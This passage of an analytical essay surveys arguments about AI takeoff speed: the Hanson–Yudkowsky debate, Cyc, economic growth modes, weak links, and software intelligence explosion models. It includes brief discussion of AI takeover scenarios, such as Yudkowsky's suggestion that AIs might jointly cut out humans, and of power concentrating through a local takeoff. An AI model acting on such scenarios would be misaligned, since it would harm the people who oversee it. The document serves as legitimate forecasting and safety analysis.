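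Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, because its skill did not depend on the names of the pieces. Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become a row of meaningless labels. He allowed that Cyc might understand the word "four," but thought it contained no knowledge of the real world. It also lacked other abilities he considered essential, including probabilistic reasoning, sensing and acting.

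Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if random strings replaced every word they spoke or heard. Yudkowsky then compared Cyc with a chimpanzee, whose mind is far more sophisticated. He said a chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs for "Paris," "is capital of" and "France" in the right order without learning any geography. Hanson answered that computers can do many things no chimpanzee can, so researchers should develop whatever weak abilities are most likely to lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might be one of those weak abilities.

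Cyc kept growing, but the self-directed learning that Lenat had predicted never began. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten rules. By Liu's count in *Cyc*, the project had 30 million rules after forty years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence.

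These figures allow a rough check on whether Cyc's content compounded. The first million rules took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 rules per person-year, and the next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. If each rule had made later ones much easier to add, the rate should have risen many times over, but it rose by about half. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of rules, and a later rule may be worth more than an early one. Even with these caveats, the figures are evidence against a working knowledge pump.

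Cyc did find practical uses. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that a company called Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could describe the patients they wanted in ordinary English, and the system was meant to show its chain of reasoning for each match. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA and Goldman Sachs also sought Cyc's help. Late in his life, Lenat proposed combining a commonsense system like Cyc with large language models.

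Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering content by hand but weaker evidence against the importance of content, because language models also contain a great deal of knowledge, learned from enormous amounts of text. Cyc was also not a good test of Hanson's argument, which depends on many groups adding to a common stock of content. Liu thinks that secrecy and insularity made the project's problems worse.

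### Why shared content means a shared takeoff

Hanson asks readers to imagine many AI developers who serve real customers, follow common standards and use much of the same content. Suppose their AIs improve mostly by adding content, and how fast they add it depends mostly on how much they already have. If one firm builds and sells a better module for reading contracts, its rivals can buy it, copy it or hire someone who knows how it works. All of them can then improve faster, so the firm speeds up the whole sector without gaining much of a lead. Hanson accepts that the sector might grow very quickly in this way.

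The gap between the best product and the rest varies between industries. Near the start of the debate, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect it, using lawn mowers and cell phones as examples. Seven of the factors bear directly on AI.

| Factor | What it means | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins help a firm win again | Widens it |
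| Grab it first | Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Widens it |
| Legal barriers | The law stops firms from sharing standards or information | Widens it |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from each other | Narrows it |
| Information leaks | Rivals can learn what the best firm is doing | Narrows it |
| Shared standards | Rivals can understand and use what leaks | Narrows it |

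If AI depends mainly on content, progress comes mostly in small steps and firms need each other's modules, so leads stay small. If it depends on a few architectural insights, one firm can get far ahead by choosing the right architecture. Hanson also sees a historical trend toward smaller leads. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were shared more widely. He attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

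Yudkowsky agreed with the factors and added "recursivity," or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Trading content works only if the buyer can use it, and Yudkowsky expected AIs to be too different to use each other's content. If two AIs with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and their thoughts are in effect in different languages. AI researchers in 2008 had no standard database of knowledge to buy and plug into a new program, and they usually found it easier to let each program learn from scratch.

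Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of styles and then converge, as cars did after early steam-powered models. Companies that stick with odd standards tend to lose. Academics had little reason to make their programs compatible, because they earn credit for papers rather than working systems. Commercial developers try much harder to match standards.

Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could build human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't do roughly this. Hanson answered that a baby's genes already contain a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct its attention and tell it things. He counted the inborn information as content too. Counting it makes the importance of content easier to defend but weakens the argument for sharing,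 because expectations built into a brain aren't modules that one mind can easily pass to another.

Even if AIs shared everything with each other, people might not keep up with them. Yudkowsky argued that AIs could advance together and then agree to cut out the slow, defenseless humans. Hanson thought they would hesitate because they would depend on the same institutions, such as property rights, to keep the peace among themselves.

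### How much architecture could still matter

In the post "Stuck In Throat," Hanson accepted that architecture can influence growth rates. But he found it hard to believe that people would soon discover an architecture that lets an AI double its abilities in, say, an hour, far faster than one would expect from any earlier trend. He also doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could summarize what different AIs can do.

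A week later Hanson put numbers on the disagreement. He imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its AI's effectiveness and gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. The AI would become about a million times more effective, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He guessed that a takeover would require growth by a factor of more than 10^20, or about 67 such insights in a row. Yudkowsky's own sketch required a factor of only 10^2 to 10^6 to reach nanotechnology, or seven to twenty doublings. They therefore disagreed about how many insights a takeover requires as well as how many there are to find.

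After their in-person debate in 2011, Hanson described what would have to be true for one AI to win. Many powerful insights into thinking in general would have to remain undiscovered, and each would have to require a redesigned mind. One team's AI would have to search for them better than all the other teams combined. It would then have to become so good at learning that within weeks it knew more than the rest of the world. The speed of computer chips wouldn't be an advantage, since every team has it. Hanson thought such insights were rare because studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and because older AI researchers regard most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones.

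Hanson later proposed a way to test this in a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. He argued that a takeoff confined to one project would need unusually lumpy progress, with a few large advances making up most of the total. Large advances tend to attract more citations, so a lumpier field should have a more unequal distribution of citations. That distribution is remarkably similar across fields, and he expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern. He noted that the test would be useless if citations depended only on how an advance ranks within its field, because the top paper would then collect the same share whether it was a small refinement or a revolution, but he thought this unlikely.

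His view also led him to tell AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate looks much too long now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. A large stock of content can evidently be built much faster than he assumed, at least when a machine can learn it from text that people have already written.

### Improvement spread over many services

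In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes a version of shared improvement that is closer to how companies build software. He treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task for a client. Translation is one service and developing new services is another, so the collection can keep extending itself without any machine rewriting its own cognitive architecture.

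AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which is one of those tasks. Each research task it takes over can speed up work on the others. By 2017, programs had already found better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

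A human brain learns and acts at the same time, but software can separate the two. A company can collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better driving system in one place, test it and send it to every car. The software in each car never modifies itself. Drexler argues that packing the whole research process into a single agent would make it harder to build without making it more useful.

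In this model, recursive self-improvement can be very fast without happening inside one AI. Drexler expects the feedback loops to tighten and sees no obvious limit to the pace. He also accepts that accelerating progress could concentrate AI capabilities in a few places. A single company could own most of the services, so dividing the work among many systems doesn't guarantee that many groups will share the gains.

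In his 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services*, Hanson welcomed the model but noted that it concerns lumpy tasks rather than lumpy innovation. Critics he quotes expected the services to merge. Rohin Shah argued that a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one built from separate parts, as had happened in computer vision and language. Another critic thought that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services with similar abilities would work more efficiently as one.

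Hanson compared these arguments to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists find that firms do better to make something themselves when it needs tight coordination with their main work, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise they do better to buy it, which keeps most firms from growing huge. The comparison supports Drexler only if the parts of an advanced AI can work together without tight coordination.

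Drexler later wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years* that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model can translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, undercuts his argument that general agents are too complex to be worth building. He still thought his account fit well, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks and use language models to produce training data for other models.

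Hanson's argument for sharing faces a similar difficulty, because a language model doesn't store its knowledge in separable parts. A rival can't easily buy one model's knowledge of chemistry and install it in another. The rival can use the whole model if the owner sells or publishes it, or train a new one on similar text. This content still spreads, but in much larger pieces than the modules Hanson had in mind.

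## The case that gains compound through economic growth

A company that trains a language model must pay for chips, electricity and data. If the model earns more than it cost, the profit can pay for a larger one. This loop involves customers and investors as well as laboratories, and its broadest version includes the whole world economy. Hanson doubts that one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, but he thinks the whole economy could start doubling every few weeks.

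### Three growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so he adapted a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred it from population because most people lived near subsistence. Hanson found very long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. He gave rounded figures for these modes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

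| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. His preferred curve from 2000 lets each growth mode blend gradually into the next, and it implies that industrial growth is still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. He also counts an earlier jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of foraging populations. The three jumps on this curve multiplied growth rates by roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

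In 2008 he widened the range to between a week and a month. He wrote that the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and that within two more years it might grow a millionfold. The range doesn't quite match the figures he gave with it, because speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives about three weeks to three months.

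The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Early industry is a separate mode in this curve, which splits one large jump into two smaller ones. The next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. When Hanson used only the data up to 1900, this simpler curve predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold.

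His preferred curve has also fit poorly since then. It implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years around 2020, but the world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. The history is good evidence that growth rates can jump, but it contains too few jumps to predict how large the next one would be. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

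According to the 2008 article, such a jump could also come from making human time and attention less scarce, since they are scarce everywhere and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. An improvement to one small sector would not be enough, because of diminishing returns. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and that accounts for less than a tenth of American output.

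Hanson pictures human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. The sea has crept inland for centuries without a growth explosion, because machines that take over one task usually make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Cheap car assembly raised the pay of car designers. But if a vast number of jobs require about the same level of ability, they form a wide plateau, and machines could take them all over after a small further improvement. Growth would then speed up, even if the machines were no smarter than people, because factories can make computer workers faster than people can raise and educate children, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers leads to more improvements in them.

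### The wrong graph

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of this forecast in June 2008, telling Hanson "You are drawing the wrong graph" in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Hanson had plotted output against time, but Yudkowsky wanted to plot the quality of new designs against the amount of problem-solving that went into them. Human brains have hardly changed, so a steady relationship between thinking and inventions also looks like a steady trend over time. If an AI's inventions include better ways of thinking, the trend over time can change completely even though that relationship stays the same.

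Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so if the next big innovation were a series of drugs, each of which raised people's IQ by five points. If it were instead a self-improving AI that thinks millions of times faster than people, he saw no reason why doublings should take as long as a month. Hanson's method forecasts monthly doublings in both cases, which Yudkowsky thought was much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for the AI.

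Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He was averaging over the possible next innovations, and he didn't claim that each would have the same effect. When Yudkowsky later asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of failure between a quarter and a half.

This is a fair defense, but a forecast that averages over unknown innovations is useful mainly when nobody knows which one is coming. If the innovation is AI, a model of how AI would raise growth should be more informative.

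### How the loop works

Cunningham and colleagues describe the economic loop for either one company or the whole world. More capable AI raises output, measured as the company's revenue or total GDP. Some of the extra money buys more chips, which can be used to train larger models, run experiments, or run more copies of the AI systems that do research. Economic activity also produces more data to learn from. All of this makes the next AI more capable.

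The loop already operates at the scale of individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI firms' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Outside investors still fund most of the firms' spending, so much of the loop depends on expected revenue. This speeds up the loop because a company can buy chips before its customers have paid for them, but the loop weakens if investors lose confidence.

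An obvious objection is that economies have reinvested for centuries without explosive growth. Machines help make more machines, but they need people to work with them, and the number of people grows slowly. Suppose 1% more machines raises output by 0.4% with the same workforce. Doubling the machines then raises both output and investment by only 32%. Because investment rises less than the stock of machines, growth slows down.

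If machines could do every task, adding machines would also add workers. In the simplest model, output is Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is annual output per dollar of machines. Suppose A is 0.5 and people reinvest a fifth of output. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years, with no slowdown. If better technology doubles A, the stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. If A keeps improving, growth is faster than exponential.

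Trammell and Korinek, economists who reviewed several strands of this literature, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause it. This emphasis is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's, since a machine that could do no more than build copies of itself would transform the economy.

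How much people save also affects the speed. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that in the familiar slow mode of growth, people's impatience to consume limits investment. If a technology raised the return on investment far enough, the only limit would be the world's total wealth. He guessed that historical trends would lead to this faster mode in about a century and a half, and that a new technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising returns.

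### Weak links

The simple model assumes that machines can do everything. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled the transition to that point, treating production as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. They derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Cunningham and colleagues count this work among the foundations of the economics of recursive self-improvement.

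Partial automation can have surprisingly small effects because tasks depend on each other. Suppose building a house takes ten tasks, each lasting a month and each starting when the last one ends. If machines do nine of them instantly, the house takes one month instead of ten. It would still take a month if the machines became a thousand times better at those nine tasks. The remaining task is a weak link, meaning it limits the speed of the whole project. Halving the time it takes would halve the construction time, so the last tasks to be automated can matter more than all the progress on the earlier ones.

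How much a weak link matters depends on how easily producers can work around it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace another. In this table, machines become a thousand times as productive at tasks that make up 90% of the work, while productivity in the other 10% doesn't change. The numbers are illustrative and come from the standard formula.

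| Elasticity of substitution | Total output multiplies by | Limit with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 500 | None |
| 0.7 | About 88 | About 215 |
| 0.5 | About 10 | 10 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or above, enough progress on the automated tasks can make up for slow progress on the others. Below 1, the other tasks eventually limit output, and only automating more of them can raise that limit. The same reasoning applies to research. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A forecast based only on how clever AI becomes leaves out the share of tasks and the bottlenecks.

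In 2025, the research group Epoch AI released GATE, an attempt to simulate the whole loop in one economic model. Investment in computing power allows AI to automate more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the model has more than forty parameters. That makes it useful for seeing how changing one assumption affects the rest, but nobody has good measurements for many of the values users must supply, so its forecasts are only as reliable as users' guesses.

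### Broad automation or automated research?

If growth depends on automating a wide range of tasks, AI's largest effects may come from outside research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They were responding to AI company leaders, who tend to describe AI's benefits mainly as faster science.

Erdil and Barnett's first argument comes from the history of growth. American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that privately funded research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this and public research about the same, together only a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

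They also compare the elasticities of output with respect to labor and research. In the United States, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that 1% more research raises it by roughly a fifth as much. By these numbers, doubling the labor available to the whole economy would raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. They calculate that the elasticity for research would be only about 0.3 even if research caused all the growth that economists can't attribute to extra labor or equipment.

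Their second argument is that research is hard to automate. They went through fourteen tasks in an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that an AI that could do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs, so broad automation should come before the automation of research.

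Erdil and Barnett think AI research is no exception, even though it happens mostly on computers, because it needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity between ideas and experiments were similar, they say, a loop that improved only software would slow to a halt before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

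They therefore expect a "general automation explosion," in which growth might eventually become at least ten times faster than today. Before that, several waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion about AI. People would have far more warning than in a takeoff that began inside one laboratory.

The historical figures measure how much equipment contributed to growth, but they don't explain why firms kept finding new equipment worth buying. Without better designs, a factory that already has plenty of looms gains little from more of them. Barnett partly addressed this in an online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. He said that the claim was about formal research, not technological progress in general, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and the workers who put inventions to use. This narrower claim is more plausible,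 but it conflicts less with the view that better technology drives growth.

The most detailed reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, mostly accepts the economics but disputes the order of events. It gives several reasons why AI research could be among the first jobs AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies understand the job well and have detailed records of how their staff do it. Mistakes also matter less in research, where one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, than in a job like surgery, which requires reliability every time.

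The reply adds that the sector with the most economic value may not matter most strategically. A country that used AI to speed up research on chips, weapons and AI itself could gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the second country's economy grew faster. Military competition could therefore push governments to apply AI to research first.

Events so far have favored the reply on timing. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, while its measured contribution to GDP is still small. This counts against the prediction that ordinary jobs would be automated first. It doesn't refute the larger claim about value, because AI could speed up its own development early and still produce most of its economic benefit later, by doing everyone else's work.

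The reply also points to a loop that Erdil and Barnett leave out, in which AI improves the design of chips. Better designs yield more computing power from the same number of factories, so this loop lies between pure software and the growth of the whole economy.

### Loops that work only together

Forethought, a research organization, separates AI progress into three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, and helps produce more chips. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, 65% for the chip technology loop, and 80% for the chip production loop. It gives the three together a higher chance still. These are subjective estimates, but they suggest a trade-off, because the loops that seem most likely to keep progress accelerating also require the most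 physical work.

The loops also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model in which discoveries in one field speed up research in others and higher output funds more research everywhere. The main loops run through software, hardware and general technology. In the model, growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. Korinek, who helped build the model, discussed it in *Will AI transform economic growth?*

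An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that making either software or hardware 1% better speeds up its own improvement by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. If only one improves, its pace of improvement rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its growth rate falls. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, which is more than its level rose, so both growth rates rise.

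Adding up a row of numbers like this doesn't work when there are more loops of unequal strength. The general test is to put all the effects into a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with only 5% of the work in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite weak links as long as automation of further tasks advanced fast enough, but people who worry about weak links doubt that the remaining tasks will be automated quickly.

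### A worked example

Cunningham and colleagues apply the general test to AI and get a condition with three terms. The first is the core loop between algorithms and capability. The second is the loop in which more output leads to more training compute and data. The third is the loop in which more output leads to more computing power for research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating if the three terms add up to more than 1.

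All the elasticities in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Effect of a 1% increase in... | On... | Invented elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability | 0.5 |
| Capability | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic improvement, directly | 0.5 |
| Capability | Output | 0.5 |
| Training compute | Capability | 0.5 |
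| Data | Capability | 0.1 |
| Experimental compute | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.3 |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.1 |

The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones enters the condition as a divisor, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, in every term that runs through algorithms. The three terms are:

- core loop: 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6
- training compute and data: 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3
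- research compute: 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2

The three loops total 1.1, so progress accelerates, although the core loop at 0.6 and the two economic loops at a combined 0.5 would each die out alone. Showing that software progress can't sustain itself on fixed hardware, or that AI revenue can't sustain itself, therefore wouldn't rule out an acceleration.

The result depends heavily on how much capability raises output. If that elasticity were 0.25 instead of 0.5, both economic terms would halve and the total would fall to 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues say there is little direct evidence about its value for GDP. The condition also assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in chips and data, which would not hold if there were a shortage of chips, power or finance.

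The second term contains a loop that doesn't involve better algorithms. If the loop's strength were greater than 1, AI progress could accelerate simply because economic growth kept funding larger training runs.

### Why the economic loop is slower

Even with a total above 1, progress can be slow if each trip around the loop takes a long time. Better algorithms can run on existing chips, but more chips require factories and power plants. The money for these has to come from customers, who first need to reorganize their work around AI, or from investors who expect customers to do so. Cunningham and colleagues cite this slowness as one reason their analysis of real data focuses on the software loop.

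A single company can go around the loop faster than the economy, because it can buy chips that someone else would have bought. The same is true of the AI industry while it is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year, far faster than the output that ultimately pays for them. Growth that fast can't continue indefinitely. If AI spending began at 1% of world output and tripled every year while the economy grew by 3%, it would equal all world output in a little over four years.

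Hanson noted in 2000 that a process growing faster than the economy almost always slows down once the economy's size limits it. Very rarely, such a process changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match. For AI to be one of these exceptions, it would have to speed up the mines, factories and construction crews that supply it.

The Y = A × K model gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to reach Hanson's two-week doubling time. Even if people reinvested everything they produced, machines would have to produce output equal to their own value, plus that of the buildings and power supply they need, about every twenty days. Hanson found it hard to see in much detail how an economy could grow that fast. With the same full reinvestment, doubling every two years would require them to produce that much only about every three years.

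## The case that automated AI research can compound on fixed hardware

A company with a fixed supply of chips could still find better ways to use them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether such improvements could keep speeding up without new factories, power plants or customers. They define software as everything that makes AI better apart from the chips, including network designs, training methods, data, and programs that let a model use tools. They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research.

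Eth and Davidson hold the supply of chips constant to see what software could do alone. Under these conditions, they estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if people do nothing to prevent it. In reality the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely. The fixed-hardware case matters for policy because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and a company could go through a software intelligence explosion without buying any.

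### Where the researchers come from

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can afterward run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that for a leading language model in 2025, the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second.

The number of copies a developer can run rises as models grow. By a standard rule for training language models, a developer with 100 times as much computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the developer can run ten times as many copies with 100 times the computing power.

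The first AI that can do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would then do only as much as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink quickly, because AI systems keep getting cheaper to run.

Adding millions of capable researchers would speed up progress at once, but it could still slow down again afterward.

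### A loop made of papers

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers' only effect is to reduce the compute needed to run AI. After enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, fizzle | Months taken | Papers needed, explosion | Months taken |
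|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | About 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, so progress slows even though the workforce has doubled. In the explosion, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many, so progress speeds up. If it kept speeding up this way forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it first.

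### The equation behind the loop

The toy model is a simple case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labor, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but when it is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less effort than people because they can share knowledge more easily.

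The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate of technology will halve by the time technology has improved fourfold. Human researchers can sustain steady growth only if their numbers keep rising, and Jones used population growth to explain why progress had continued.

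Automation provides another way to increase L. If A stands for algorithmic efficiency and C for the fixed stock of computing power, the amount of AI labor is L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

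The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. If cumulative research effort doubles during a period of steady growth, useful effort doubles λ times after allowing for duplication. Each doubling of useful effort produces 1/β doublings of efficiency, so efficiency doubles λ/β times. The condition λ > β is therefore the same as r > 1.

The values of λ and β in this table are invented.

| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
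|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% shorter |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 23% longer |

The first two rows have the same r, but growth accelerates more gently in the second because there is more duplication. So r determines whether growth accelerates, and both r and λ affect how sharply. The toy model has no duplication, so λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.71 in the explosion.

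The idea of letting technology supply its own researchers is older than the recent models. Ord traces it to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999), who applied it to AI that designs faster chips.

### Accumulation inside one company

This model combines parts of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. As in Hanson's account of content, progress is a stock that builds up through many contributions. The equation implies that A^β grows in step with all the useful research done so far. No single insight has to transform the field, and Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary software improvements. But those improvements also change the system that does the research, as Yudkowsky expected, and this can happen inside one company.

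Hanson doubted a local takeoff because no team makes more than a small share of the progress it depends on, but automation could change that. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide work on AI software, most of them on less advanced systems. One company with the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers could do more research than everyone else combined.

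In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore expect a software intelligence explosion to strongly concentrate power among the owners of the AI chips and algorithms.

However, the equation doesn't show that the gains would stay within one company, because C and A could stand for one company's chips and methods or for the whole world's. If discoveries leaked quickly, or if several companies automated their research at about the same time, the industry could accelerate together, as Hanson would predict.

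### What the equation takes for granted

The equation assumes that r stays constant. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by comparison with industries such as shipbuilding and aerospace, where costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The pattern has held for decades for solar panels and transistors. This evidence is indirect, because making a product is not the same as researching it. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their analysis could be badly wrong if some other relationship fits AI better.

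Even if the relationship holds for now, r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first AI able to automate research will be close to that limit. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by age thirty, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If that is right, training could become about a hundred times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning, and nothing suggests that human learning is as efficient as learning can be.

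The simple model also leaves out experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat research as a combination of AI labor and experimental compute. If the elasticity of research input with respect to labor is 0.5, r is half of λ/β. In the first row of the table above, r would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

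Long training runs could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times quicker and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. This would allow progress to keep accelerating, but less quickly.

### More labor or more intelligence?

When L = C × A, efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers without making any of them smarter. Ord therefore calls the process a labor explosion and says researchers have not yet modeled an actual intelligence explosion. He still thinks the simple model is useful as a lower bound. Developers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably do both.

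Eth and Davidson account for intelligence by converting it into labor. They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. This keeps the equation usable but requires an estimate of how many copies a smarter model is worth. Davidson and Houlden attempt that estimate and describe their assumptions as speculative.

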